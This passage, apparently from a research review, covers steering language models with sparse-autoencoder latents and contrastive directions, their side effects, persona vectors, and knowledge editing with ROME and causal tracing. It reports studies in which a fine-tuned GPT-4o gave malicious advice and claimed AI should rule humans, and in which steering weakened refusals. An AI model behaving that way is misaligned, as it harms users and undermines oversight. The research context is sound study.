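Their study covers one layer of one small model and measures effects only on the next token. Those effects could be diffuse even if the latent has a simple effect a layer or two after the intervention.

### The same operation on different words

The pointer-like latents were still important to the model. Hoang and colleagues removed all the latents for a task at once, on prompts the model had answered correctly. In the label task, removing nine latents from one SAE cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%. Removing nine other latents that were about as active left accuracy at 93.6% on average.

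Accuracy dropped more than in the matched controls for all four tasks and all three SAEs, but the size of the drop varied widely. With another SAE, removing the five latents for copying lowered accuracy only to 95.7%, compared with 98.3% for the controls. These tests removed whole sets of latents, so they don't show how much each latent contributed.

Latents with such inconsistent effects can matter so much partly because $C$ can be low even when a latent does the same thing in every prompt. Suppose that removing a copying latent always lowers the score of the word to be copied by 3 and changes nothing else. If the word is "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another, only the score for "apple" falls in the first prompt, and only the score for "car" falls in the second. These two changes are at right angles, so their cosine is zero. Across prompts with many different words, $C$ would be close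 to zero and the latent would look completely unreliable, even though its effect on copying is identical every time.

Low consistency in the scores of individual tokens therefore doesn't refute premise 5 for an operation. A fairer test would measure how the score of the correct word changes in each prompt. But the result does rule out using most of these latents as fixed controls over particular words. Someone who adds the direction of a copying latent can't know which word it will promote without knowing what the prompt contains.

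### Replicating SAE steering on an open model

Ronge and colleagues used public SAEs for all 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B to try to reproduce the steering demonstrations of Templeton and colleagues. The basic method worked. Turning up a coffee latent changed the model's continuation of "My favorite drink is" from "a margarita" to "coffee". A latent for sadness and regret made the model write sorrowful text even after "The best thing that ever happened to me was", the kind of consistency premise 5 requires.

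Other latents were more erratic. A tennis latent changed the model's stated favourite sport from baseball to soccer at strength 1, and to tennis only at strength 2. A latent for coffee's effects on health produced coffee at strength 5 but "a simple cup of hot tea" at strength 6. A latent labelled as referring to pigeons made the model name the American robin as an example of a bird at every reported strength.

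The effect of steering also depended on the layer. Steering worked best in the middle layers, tended to produce chaotic text in early ones and had little influence in late ones. Three latents in different layers had the same label, "references to coffee", but affected the output differently.

Some of these failures come more from wrong labels than from unstable effects. The latent does much the same thing in different contexts, but not what its label suggests. For example, one of the three coffee latents responds to the letters "coff". When Ronge and colleagues steered against it in a sentence about a funeral, the model avoided "coffin" and wrote "casket". Steering against a latent labelled as exposure to hazards removed the word "exposure" from a text about photography.

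Ronge and colleagues chose their examples by hand and don't estimate how common such failures are. They also show only one short sample at each setting, so the switch from baseball to soccer could be chance. They argue that easily found failures are already a concern if people want to use steering for safety.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen studied how three small models talk about themselves. In Qwen3-1.7B and Llama 3.1 8B, amplifying the main latent for this style of self-description put the same vocabulary into text on unrelated subjects, including recipes and explanations of car engines. But the strength and sign at which a latent's effects appeared differed between models, and finding the right setting required trying a range of values.

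In the position paper *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that inconsistent effects undermine the use of latents for debugging. A programmer who repairs a faulty component expects the repair to work wherever the program uses that component. If the same intervention has different effects on similar inputs, the latent is more like a correlated direction than a component. They cite a latent for refusing requests that was found in chat conversations but did not carry over to ordinary web text.

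### Control that adapts to the context

If the same intervention has different effects on different inputs, a researcher could adjust it to suit each input. Hoang and colleagues suggest that controlling operations such as copying may require this, and several recent methods already do it.

*IDEEA* (2026) describes the use of one direction for every input as a central limitation of ordinary steering, and chooses the direction from the current activation. *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) instead multiplies selected numbers in the activation, so the size of the push depends on what is already there:

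$$\hat{x}_i = x_i + \gamma_i x_i$$

This keeps the change proportional to the original value, but a value close to zero stays close to zero, so the method is better at strengthening something already present than at introducing something new.

*Learning to Steer* (2025), which studies models that process images and text, calculates a separate steering vector for each input. It adds a prompt for the desired behaviour to the input, then does the same with a prompt for the undesired behaviour, and subtracts one resulting activation from the other. Because the right pair of prompts won't be available for every input in real use, it also trains a predictor to estimate the vector from the input alone.

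Adaptive control can work. The best steering method on AxBench was a network that computes a different adjustment at each token, and it did much better than any single direction. But this success doesn't support the argument from reading to control, according to which a person who knows what a unit represents also knows what changing it will do. With an adaptive method, much of that knowledge is in the network that computes the adjustments, and its adjustments on unfamiliar inputs need testing just as a fixed direction's effects do.

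Whether the idea of a module still applies depends on what a module must keep constant. If it must have the same effect every time, like a dial, few of the latents that Hoang and colleagues tested qualify. But a module could instead be like a function in a computer program, which performs the same operation each time but gives a result that depends on its input. Pearl's definition of modularity allows this. In $B = b + ab$, the effect of $a$ varies from text to text while the equation stays the same.

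Pointer-like latents may be modules in this second sense, and that could be enough for removing a behaviour. When Hoang and colleagues removed the nine latents for the label task, the model failed on more than four fifths of the prompts it had previously got right, although the correct word differed from prompt to prompt. A fixed intervention therefore had a fairly consistent effect on the behaviour. The same could be true of deception, which involves different words each time. If removing the latents reliably stopped the model from deceiving, a developer could suppress deception even if the effects on individual tokens were inconsistent.

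However, an intervention that reliably removes one operation may also impair others. In the same SAE, four of the five latents for copying were among the nine for the label task, so removing those nine to stop the model from assigning labels would probably impair its copying too.

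## Steering broad traits and its side effects

Most tests so far used narrow concepts, such as a verb's tense or a city's country. Developers often want to control broader traits, such as how biased a model is, how readily it makes things up or how much it flatters people. These traits affect many kinds of answers, so it is harder to tell which changes are part of the trait and which are side effects.

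### Directions built from contrasting examples

Researchers usually steer a trait with a direction computed from two sets of examples, one that shows the trait and one that doesn't, as in the representation engineering of Zou and colleagues. The simplest version subtracts one average activation from the other:

$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i^{+} - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i^{-}$$

If each activation is a sum of features, $h = \sum_k f_k w_k$, this is the same as

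$$v = \sum_k \left(\bar{f}_k^{+} - \bar{f}_k^{-}\right) w_k$$

where $\bar{f}_k^{+}$ and $\bar{f}_k^{-}$ are the average activities of feature $k$ in the two sets. The direction therefore includes every feature whose average differs between the sets. Suppose the honest examples score 1 higher on honesty than the dishonest ones, but also 0.5 higher on politeness. Steering with $v$ then adds half a unit of politeness for every unit of honesty, even if the two features are at right angles. Collecting more examples of the same kind removes chance differences but not this one.

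The main axis of the differences between pairs, which Zou and colleagues used, can also capture the wrong trait, because it follows whatever differs most between the two texts. Suppose the two texts in each pair differ by 1 in honesty and by 3 in length, and the honest text is the longer one in half of the pairs. The main axis is then length, because the texts differ most in length. The average difference contains only honesty, because the differences in length cancel out, though averaging would keep any other trait that differed consistently between the honest and dishonest texts.

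*Shifting Perspectives* (2025) applies steering vectors to eight kinds of social bias, with 300 training examples for each. It steers at the layer where a linear boundary best separates the two groups of examples. This choice assumes that the best layer for detecting a bias is also a good one for changing it, which is premise 3 applied to layers.

### Social bias in Claude 3 Sonnet

In Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), Esin Durmus and colleagues followed up the Golden Gate Bridge demonstration by measuring the effects of steering. They chose 29 latents from Claude 3 Sonnet that seemed relevant to social bias or politics and steered with each at strengths from −20 to 20.

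Steering at strengths between −5 and 5 had relatively little effect on accuracy in two tests, one of general knowledge and one of medical knowledge. Accuracy dropped sharply outside this range, which was about the same for all 29 latents. In one example from the study's appendix, the model had to complete a sentence about asking a nurse a question. With a latent for awareness of gender bias at strength 5, the model called the nurse "she" and added a comment on women in nursing. At strength 12, it ignored the sentence and wrote about elementary school teachers.

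Even within the safe range, some latents changed biases they weren't named for. Raising the gender bias latent from −5 to 5 increased the model's gender bias score by 10% and its age bias score by 13%. The latent responds to discussions of gender bias, and its label doesn't show whether raising it makes the model more or less biased, so the increase in gender bias isn't that strange. The increase in age bias is harder to explain, since the latent doesn't necessarily activate on texts about age.

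The results for politics were similar. A latent for opposition to abortion raised the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6 percentage points, while a latent for immigrants taking jobs, which someone choosing by label would have picked, raised it by only 3.9.

This need not mean that the abortion latent has a badly aimed direction. Opinions on the two subjects tend to go together, so a model that takes on one view may take on the other as a consequence. As with moving Paris to Japan, a prompt can help to check this. Durmus and colleagues tried prompts on both subjects, which gives the following comparison, in percentage points:

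| Change | Anti-abortion answers | Anti-immigration answers |
|---|---|---|
| Steer the anti-abortion latent from −5 to 5 | +50 | +22 |
| Prompt: from generally for abortion rights to generally against | +70 | +35 |
| Prompt: from strongly for abortion rights to strongly against | +55 | +8 |
| Prompt: from generally for immigration to cautious about it | +22 | +48 |
| Prompt: from strongly for immigration to strongly against | +12 | +49 |

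Steering moved immigration answers 0.43 times as much as abortion answers. The ratio was 0.50 for the moderate abortion prompts, so much of the apparent side effect could come from how the model associates political views. But the ratio was only 0.14 for the strong prompts, so the comparison depends a lot on the wording. The measurements are also noisy because the researchers estimated each probability from ten samples per question.

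Two latents did better, one for neutrality and one for multiple perspectives. Strengthening either one tended to reduce all nine kinds of bias in the test. At strength 5, the multiple perspectives latent lowered the age bias score by 17% and the disability bias score by 7%, with no loss of accuracy on the bias test. These broad effects are ones a developer would want.

Durmus and colleagues conclude that steering with latents may not yet reliably make targeted changes. They studied only 29 of millions of latents, and they applied steering to the user's question as well as the model's answer, which may have made the effects less precise.

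Other early work also found side effects. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) steered Phi-3 Mini, a small model, to refuse harmful requests more often, but the model also refused more safe ones. Its scores on factual recall and reasoning fell too, even though it never refused a question in those tests. *Mind the coherence gap* compared prompting with Auto Steer, a tool from Goodfire, and found that steering had trouble keeping the text coherent.

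### Measuring everything else

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) measured side effects more systematically with *SteeringSafety*, a benchmark first released as SteeringControl. They steered three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters and tested each on 18 datasets covering nine kinds of behaviour. The steering targets included social bias and two kinds of hallucination: contradicting a text given to the model, and making claims no source supports.

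Each test has a score $y$ between 0 and 1, which steering changes to $y'$. The benchmark defines

$$\text{effectiveness} = \text{mean}\left(\frac{y' - y}{1 - y}\right), \qquad \text{entanglement} = \sqrt{\text{mean}\left((y' - y)^2\right)}$$

with the first mean taken over tests of the target and the second over all the others. Effectiveness is the share of the possible improvement that steering achieved. Entanglement is the typical size of the changes elsewhere, and it counts improvements as well as damage.

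Steering had little side effect on reasoning, with entanglement below 2% in every case. The largest effects were on social behaviours, such as flattery and favouring certain brands, and on moral and political judgments, where entanglement was above 10% in Llama 3.1 8B and about 5% in the other models. These are averages, and the largest single drop in a social behaviour was 76%. Steering that weakened refusals changed nearly every other kind of behaviour tested.

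Steering against hallucination also changed the models' political answers, in one case by 25% towards the right and in another by 28% towards the left. Gemma 2 2B tended to move left and Llama right. If avoiding hallucinations itself changed political answers, both models should have moved the same way, so these shifts seem more likely to come from the particular vector and model.

Side effects can depend on the steering method as well as the trait. When Siu and colleagues steered Llama against unsupported claims, a main-axis direction also made it contradict the given text less often, while an average-difference direction, computed from multiple-choice answers, made it do so more often. The two methods also differed in where they applied the vector, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the direction.

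The benchmark also reports the ratio of effectiveness to entanglement, which can be high even when steering changes the target no more than anything else. The method based on that of Zou and colleagues had ratios of 7.05 and 8.37 for reducing bias in Gemma and Qwen 2.5 7B, but no method achieved even 20% of the possible improvement in bias. The benchmark divides only effectiveness by the room for improvement, so a high starting score raises the ratio. For example, if steering raises a bias score from 0.90 to 0.92 and changes every other score by 0.02, effectiveness is 0.20 and entanglement is 0.02, a ratio of 10. With a starting score of 0.50, the same changes would give a ratio of 2. Bias scores started high, so their ratios look better than those for hallucination, where the best was 1.76.

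Siu and colleagues normally rejected any steering setting that changed the model's next-token predictions on ordinary instructions more than slightly. Without this check, hallucination steering was more effective, but entanglement often more than doubled. The check may partly explain why reasoning stayed stable, because it excludes the settings most likely to damage the model in general.

Conditional steering, which applies the vector only when the prompt's activations resemble those of a chosen set of prompts, worked better. It made hallucination steering more effective with only minor extra side effects. It was less successful for bias, because prompts about bias resemble ordinary ones and the steering switched on when it shouldn't have. Conditional steering limits how often the side effects occur but doesn't make the direction more selective.

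Siu and colleagues suggest superposition as a possible cause of the side effects, but say they haven't tested this. The same pattern could also come from differences between the two sets of training examples, or from later layers that link one behaviour to another.

### Directions that move a whole character

In *Persona Vectors*, Chen and colleagues (2025) built vectors for traits such as evil, sycophancy and making up facts. Given only a description of a trait, a language model writes instructions that encourage or discourage it, and the vector is the average difference between the resulting activations. Steering with these vectors changed how strongly a model showed the trait across many questions. When the researchers trained models on flawed data, the activations shifted along the vectors, and models with larger shifts tended to show the traits more strongly. Steering against a vector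 after training reduced the trait but also tended to lower scores on general knowledge.

Training can also change a model's whole character unintentionally. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), researchers took GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main chat model, and fine-tuned it (trained it further on a small set of examples) to write code with security flaws without telling the user. On questions unrelated to code, the model sometimes gave malicious advice or said that AI should rule over humans. This didn't happen when the training prompts asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. The code was equally flawed in both cases, so the model seems to have learned something about the kind of character that would write it.

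In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI used an SAE to look for this character. They compared latent activations before and after fine-tuning, then steered with the latents that had become more active. The most influential latent responded to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models less misaligned. The latent's label was a good guide to its effect, but the researchers had found the latent partly by testing that effect, so the result is weaker evidence that labels alone are enough to predict what latents do.

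Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, studied how such characters are put together. They compared Gemma 3 4B in its default assistant role with the same model playing a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog, and with characters in stories it wrote. They looked for latents that were active at the start of the model's turn or on the words "you" and "I", then steered the model with each one on 12 prompts. After filtering, 108 to 225 latents remained at each of three layers.

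The assigned roles shared many latents with the assistant. A latent that makes the model validate the user's feelings was active in at least 99.5% of samples for the assistant and all four roles, including the dog. Characters in stories mostly lacked these assistant latents. In later layers, each role gained latents for its own tone and subject matter, such as "childlike" for the dog.

Two latents in the early layer acted almost like a switch between the assistant and an immersed character. One was active in every story and in nearly every sample for three of the four roles, but in only 4.3% of the assistant's samples. Strengthening either latent made the writing more literary and gave the character more depth, while weakening them made the model sound like an assistant trying to play a part.

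Danilov and colleagues also tested whether a group of latents including these two affected the character only because their directions overlapped with it. They measured how far steering moved later activations along the line from assistant to role, then subtracted the movement expected from overlap alone. The remaining movement was clearly larger than for random latents. The later layers therefore seem to carry the change further, as expected if the model computes the character and it is not just a by-product of how the model stores features.

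The researchers kept only latents with a consistent effect, so the results don't show how common such latents are. A language model judged each latent by its most coherent effect, which is a reasonable way to find out what the latent does but a poor way to tell which behaviors it leaves unchanged.

### Modules at a coarser grain

Herbert Simon's idea of near-decomposability may describe these results. Traits such as evil or immersion could be modules whose parts change together, even if no part can be controlled separately. Siu and colleagues' results fit this loosely, since steering one trait often changed social behaviour or moral judgment but hardly affected reasoning. A language model's character and its reasoning might therefore be two nearly separate blocks.

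The evidence for this is mixed. Steering lowered reasoning or knowledge scores in some of the other studies, so the separation holds only within a limited range of steering strengths. Researchers could also explain away failures by calling any side effect part of the module after the fact. To avoid this, they would have to list in advance what belongs to a module, then check that those things change together on new prompts. The political shifts would fail this test across models, because Gemma and Llama moved in opposite directions.

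Broad control seems to be easier than narrow control. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) tested steering at several levels of detail, on subjects such as personality and language, and found that steering became steadily less effective as the goals became more specific. In Danilov and colleagues' work, the early layer had latents that could bring back the whole assistant, whereas the last layer they studied had narrower ones, such as a latent for being a Google model called Gemma. This suggests that a researcher might be able to choose how broad a change to make by choosing the layer.

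Whether broad modules are good for control depends on what a developer wants to change. Steering a direction that affects the whole character could suppress even forms of deception that nobody has thought of, while steering a set of narrow latents would probably miss some. But if flattery and friendliness belong to one module, a developer would have trouble reducing flattery while keeping the model friendly. Broad modules also mean that a small mistake in training can have wide effects, as happened when models were trained on insecure code.

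Controlling models through their characters may also stop working as models change. *A case for model persona research* acknowledges that some tendencies might be useful for almost any goal, in which case strong enough training could produce them regardless of the model's character. Very capable systems might also have characters so unlike human ones that researchers don't know which traits to look for.

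### Changes that do not spread

Developers can have the opposite problem, where a change meant to be broad stays narrow. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) says that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape the character of Anthropic's Claude models often change their behaviour only in narrow contexts. Premise 5 fails here for training rather than steering. A model may learn to behave well in situations like those in its training data without developing a character that leads it to behave well elsewhere.

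Training on insecure code can change a model's whole character, yet training meant to improve its character often doesn't. This may be because the two kinds of training give the model different information about why to act in a certain way. *Teaching Claude Why* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that training on demonstrations of good behaviour was often not enough. Training on documents about Claude's constitution, which describes how the model should act and why, improved its behaviour on tests that looked nothing like the documents. Stories about AIs behaving admirably also helped, as did conversations in which Claude advised people on ethical dilemmas.

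These results fit the idea that a change spreads only when it affects a shared character. But the training experiments don't show which internal units changed. Neither a latent's label nor the topic of the training data seems to be enough to predict how far an intervention will spread.

Lindsey mainly describes a change in how his team uses interpretability. The team used to focus on a long-term plan to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components. It now gives more weight to safety work that could be useful within 18 months, such as monitoring models' activations for problems that don't show up in their written reasoning, and finding the causes of bad behaviour after it happens. Monitoring requires being able to read features separately, but not to control them separately.

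## Editing stored facts: where they are found and what else changes

Knowledge editing has to change one fact in weights that also serve many others. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* points out that training a model on the new fact while penalising every other change would take a lot of compute, because there are so many other facts. If the model stores the fact in one place, an editor can instead locate that place, change it and leave the rest alone. Applied to weights, premise 3 implies that the place where researchers find a fact should also be the place to change it.

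### Causal tracing

The best-known way to locate a fact is causal tracing, which Meng and colleagues introduced along with ROME. It runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

1. In the clean run, the model answers normally and the researchers record every activation.
2. In the corrupted run, they add noise to the vectors for the subject's tokens, so the model can no longer tell which building the prompt is about.
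3. In the restored run, the noise stays, but they put back the clean activation at one token and one layer.

The indirect effect of that activation is how much of the right answer's probability it brings back:

$$\mathrm{IE} = P_{\text{restored}}(\text{Seattle}) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(\text{Seattle})$$

In an example from *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), noise lowered the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. Repeating the third run for every token and layer maps where the missing information passes through.

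Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL. Noise lowered the right answer's probability by an average of 18.6 percentage points, and restoring a single activation at layer 15 recovered 8.7 of those points. That activation was at the last token of the subject's name, well before the model had to answer. At this token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

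An activation in the residual stream contains everything that lower layers have added, so a large effect from restoring an activation doesn't show which layer caused it. To find out, Meng and colleagues froze the MLP outputs at that token in their corrupted state. Restoring an activation in the lowest layers then no longer helped recover the correct answer, but restoring one in higher layers still did. They concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about the subject, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of these middle MLPs could store a given fact equally well.

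### From tracing to editing

ROME builds on this by rewriting one middle MLP, with the key $k_*$ taken from the last token of the subject's name. To move the Space Needle to Paris, it needs a new value $v_*$ for that key. Leaving out an average over random contexts, this is the vector $z$ that minimises

$$-\log P_z(\text{Paris}) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(P_z \,\Vert\, P\right)$$

where $P_z$ gives the model's predictions when $z$ replaces the MLP's output. The first term makes "Paris" likely, and the second, computed on the prompt "Space Needle is a", protects the subject's other properties. ROME then writes the pair into the matrix $W$ with a rank-one update, the product of one column and one row. With $C$ again summarising how keys are distributed, the output for any other key $k$ changes by

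$$\hat{W}k - Wk = p(k_*, k)\,(v_* - Wk_*), \qquad p(k_*, k) = \frac{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

The overlap $p$ is 1 for the Space Needle itself. A subject with an overlap of 0.1 receives a tenth of the change.

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, their own set of 21,919 false facts. In GPT-2 XL, editing made the new answer more likely than the old one in 100% of cases for the original prompt and 96.4% for reworded prompts. When they varied the layer and token they edited, the edits carried over to reworded prompts best at around layer 18, close to the site that tracing had found. They took this as confirmation that they knew where the model stores facts.

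### Editing in the wrong place works too

That comparison used averages over many facts. Hase and colleagues asked whether tracing an individual fact shows where to edit that fact. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, already knew. For each fact, they traced the MLPs in windows of five layers, then used ROME to insert a false answer at each of nine layers. They measured success as the share of the possible increase in the new answer's probability:

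$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}$$

ROME scored 99% on average at layer 6, its default, and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last. Yet tracing located many facts outside layers 4 to 9, the range that ROME and its successor MEMIT usually edit. The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13 at layer 6 and close to zero at most layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

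These percentages overstate the case a little, because edits succeed at almost every layer and leave hardly any variation for tracing to explain. Much of the 94.7% may reflect the failure at layer 28. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editors, including fine-tuning, and other tasks, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. In these tests the layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, which left more for tracing to explain, yet tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

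The strongest relationship appeared in an artificial task modeled on causal tracing, where the edit had to make the model answer correctly despite noise added to the subject. Even there, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than choosing the layer from the tracing results.

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override what other layers add, because information accumulates in the residual stream. If so, many layers could store a given fact and some happen to do so, much as Meng and colleagues had conjectured. But Hase and colleagues also point out that arbitrarily swapping a transformer's layers does great damage, so it should matter where information enters the stream.

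They also propose that tracing finds where activations carry a fact, whereas editing requires knowing where a change to the weights would have the right effect. Similarly, a traffic count can show which road most people take to a city, but not where a new sign would divert them best.

The result refutes the idea that causal tracing can be used to choose which layer to edit for an individual fact. It doesn't refute the broader findings that the last token of the subject matters and that MLPs are better to edit than attention. It also doesn't show that facts have no location, since a better method might find one.

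A successful edit can be weak evidence that the fact is stored at the edited location. Wang and Veitch (2025) tested this in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* by searching for the best possible edit at a given location. In their example, the evidence from editing looked strong, but the best edits at random locations could change the model's behaviour as effectively as aligning the full model. Meng and colleagues' success with ROME is therefore weak evidence that they had found where the facts were stored.

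### Later tests of tracing

Part of the problem may be that traces are unstable. When Benz and colleagues traced the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, the trace led to layer 16 for one wording, layer 12 for another and layer 20 for a third. A measurement that changes this much with the wording can't correlate strongly with anything, even if the fact has a fixed location. However, they tried only a few examples.

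*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) repeated the comparison on models that generate text by filling in masked tokens. In LLaDA, the tracing effect and edit success rose and fell together across layers, with a correlation of 0.98. In Dream, the correlation was 0.33 because edits kept working beyond the layers where tracing effects were large. Two other ways of locating facts agreed with tracing in both models, so a faulty tracing method is unlikely to explain the difference. The LLaDA result is consistent with Hase and colleagues' finding because it compares layers rather than individual facts. Tracing can identify a generally good range of layers even if it can't show which layer is best for a particular fact, such as one about the Eiffel Tower.

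Other kinds of knowledge may not have a single location. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) traced rules in several forms. Formulas and verbal descriptions had their largest effects in earlier layers, and particular instances in middle layers. The paper therefore uses tracing to choose several groups of layers to edit, so that all the forms change together.

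### Consequences that do not follow

If Lionel Messi moves to another team, the league he plays in may change too. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduces RippleEdits, a benchmark that tests whether editing one fact in a model also updates the facts that follow from it. RAVEL uses the opposite scoring, counting a change in a city's language as an error when only its country was meant to change.

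In one example, the edit gives the musician Prince a new brother, Nicholas Carminowe. The model should then also know that:

- Prince is Nicholas's sibling (logical generalisation).
- The profession of Prince's sibling can be Nicholas's profession (a two-step question that continues from the new answer).
- The founder of Paisley Park Records has a brother called Nicholas (a two-step question that leads to the edited subject).
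- Prince Roger Nelson has the same brother, because he is the same person.
- Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sister.
- Prince's mother is still the same.

Cohen and colleagues applied ROME, MEMIT and MEND to models with up to 20 billion parameters. MEMIT spreads ROME's kind of update over several layers, and MEND trains a second network to produce the edit. They counted only edits that had succeeded and questions that the model could answer before the edit. Average accuracy still ranged from 38% to 66%. The models nearly always recognised the subject under another name, but did much worse on most other questions. These are the results for GPT-2 XL, in percent:

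| Type of question | MEND | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | 39.1 | 26.5 | 29.0 |
| Two steps, continuing from the new answer | 17.0 | 37.9 | 35.3 |
| Two steps, leading to the edited subject | 13.6 | 37.7 | 39.1 |
| Other facts about the subject that should stay the same | 34.4 | 37.6 | 39.1 |

Larger models did better, but logical generalisation was harder for popular subjects. With ROME on GPT-J, accuracy on logical generalisation questions was 53.8% for randomly chosen subjects and 5.5% for popular ones. Popular subjects have more related facts that an edit should change.

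In a sample of 200 failures after ROME edits to LLaMA with 7 billion parameters, the model kept the old answer in only 20.5%. It avoided answering in 45%, with words such as "unknown", and gave a wrong or unrelated answer in the rest. In most of these failures, the edit had disturbed the related knowledge without updating it.

Cohen and colleagues got better results by leaving the weights alone and stating the new fact before the question, in a sentence beginning "Imagine that". On LLaMA, this beat ROME by 29 percentage points on average. The model could therefore often infer the consequences of the new fact when the fact was in the prompt. A model edited with ROME has to retrieve the fact from its weights first. ROME looks for a value that produces the new answer to one kind of prompt, so nothing in the method requires the model to use that answer in further reasoning.

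Some related facts can't change with an edit because the model handles each direction of a relation separately. Meng and colleagues note that "The Space Needle is in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need two separate edits. *ChainEdit* (2025) uses logical rules to extend an edit to the facts it implies, but still calls logical generalisation the hardest category. It also describes research that attributes successful ripple effects to similar gradients. If two facts depend on the weights in similar ways, a change that updates one tends to update the other. Ripple effects would then depend as much on how the model stores the facts as on how they are logically related.

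### Other facts that change

ROME mostly leaves facts about similar subjects unchanged. For each edit, CounterFact includes prompts about other subjects with the same true answer, such as other landmarks in Seattle. In GPT-2 XL, the true answer was more probable than the new one on 78.1% of these prompts before editing and 75.4% afterwards. In GPT-J, the score fell from 83.0% to 78.9%. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered it to 40.4% in GPT-2 XL and 10.3% in GPT-J. When Meng and colleagues changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, two other editing methods also made the model describe the physicist Robert Millikan as a medical scientist, but ROME did not.

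Edits preserve other facts about the same subject much less well. After an edit with ROME, GPT-2 XL kept only 37.6% of the answers that should have stayed the same, all of which it had given correctly before (last row of the table above). The questions all share one key, and the term meant to protect the subject's other properties compares predictions on only one prompt, which seems too few.

Whether an edit looks clean therefore depends on which other facts a test includes. Meng and colleagues warn that the popular zsRE benchmark is insensitive to side effects because it draws its unrelated facts from a very large pool, whereas errors are most likely among neighbouring subjects. ROME had no effect on the benchmark's score for unrelated facts.

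### General ability after many edits

Editing methods meant for practical use have to make many changes to the same model. Gu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models*, tested four methods on GPT-2 XL and two 7-billion-parameter LLaMA models. They then gave the edited models eight tasks unrelated to the edits, including arithmetic, summarisation and sentiment analysis.

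A single edit with Knowledge Neurons reduced performance to nearly zero on every task, although it changed less than 1% of the parameters. With ROME, performance fluctuated and tended to fall as the number of edits grew. MEND and MEMIT can insert many facts at once, and larger batches usually reduced performance more.

Gu and colleagues blame the size of the changes. They compared each weight in the matrix that ROME edits in GPT-2 XL with its original value:

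| Number of edits | Weights changed by more than 7.7% | Weights changed by more than 17.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| 5 | 49.2% | 28.9% |
| 10 | 67.4% | 46.2% |
| 15 | 72.8% | 52.2% |

Even a rank-one update can alter every number in the matrix. Fifteen edits noticeably changed most of the weights.

To limit the harm, Gu and colleagues kept only the 40% of weight changes that were largest relative to the original weights and set the rest to zero. The edits remained more than 94% as effective, and the models retained more of their ability on most tasks, though sentiment analysis was still difficult. This supports their explanation, since a smaller total change did less harm. They don't know whether the method works for much larger numbers of edits.

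### Interference between stored facts

Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, offer a more specific explanation, based on the overlap $p$ in ROME's formula. After $n$ edits, the value stored for some other fact $j$ has shifted by

$$\Delta_j = \sum_{i=1}^{n} p(k_i, k_j)\,\delta_i$$

where $k_i$ is the key for edit $i$ and $\delta_i$ is the change that the edit makes to its own value. Later edits disturb earlier ones in the same way, so the oldest edits suffer most. The shift is zero for every fact only if no two keys overlap. As with overlapping features, a model with more facts than dimensions can't achieve this.

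The matrix $C^{-1}$ in the formula rescales the space so that keys vary equally in every direction, which statisticians call whitening. The relevant overlap is between two keys after this rescaling, not the ordinary angle between them. Hu and colleagues measured $p$ for 128 facts at a time in every layer of 11 models with up to 13 billion parameters. Most values were close to zero, but every layer had some large ones. Overlap tended to be weaker in larger models from the same family, so editing should interfere less in them.

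The most striking examples came from the first layer, where "Vladimir Mayakovsky" and "Vladimir Bukovsky" had an overlap above 0.95 in four models and of 1.00 in GPT-J. Changing Mayakovsky's native language to French also changed Bukovsky's. "Windows 8.1" and "Mac OS X 10.1" also had an overlap of 1.00 in GPT-J. Hu and colleagues suggest that such pairs are closely related in meaning, but the overlap may have a simpler cause. ROME takes its key from the last token of the name, and both names in each pair probably end in the same token. GPT-J's first MLP processes that token before attention has added any context, so it would produce identical keys. Editing at a later layer, as ROME normally does, could avoid this problem.

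*Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) also traces unwanted changes to correlations in the model's internal space, and adds that these correlations need not match the relations people see between facts. If so, an edit's side effects would be hard to predict from its content.

Hu and colleagues call superposition the fundamental reason why repeated editing fails. Their derivation shows that overlap must cause interference, but they don't measure how much of the collapse it explains. They also expect interference to grow in proportion to the number of edits, which would require the shifts from different edits to point in similar directions. Shifts in unrelated directions would partly cancel. With a typical overlap of 0.05, the combined shift would then be about 0.2 times the size of one deliberate edit after 15 edits, and about 1.6 times after 1,000.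 Even this slower growth would eventually overwrite most facts. It could also speed up, because each new edit has to correct for the damage from earlier ones.

### Editing under realistic conditions

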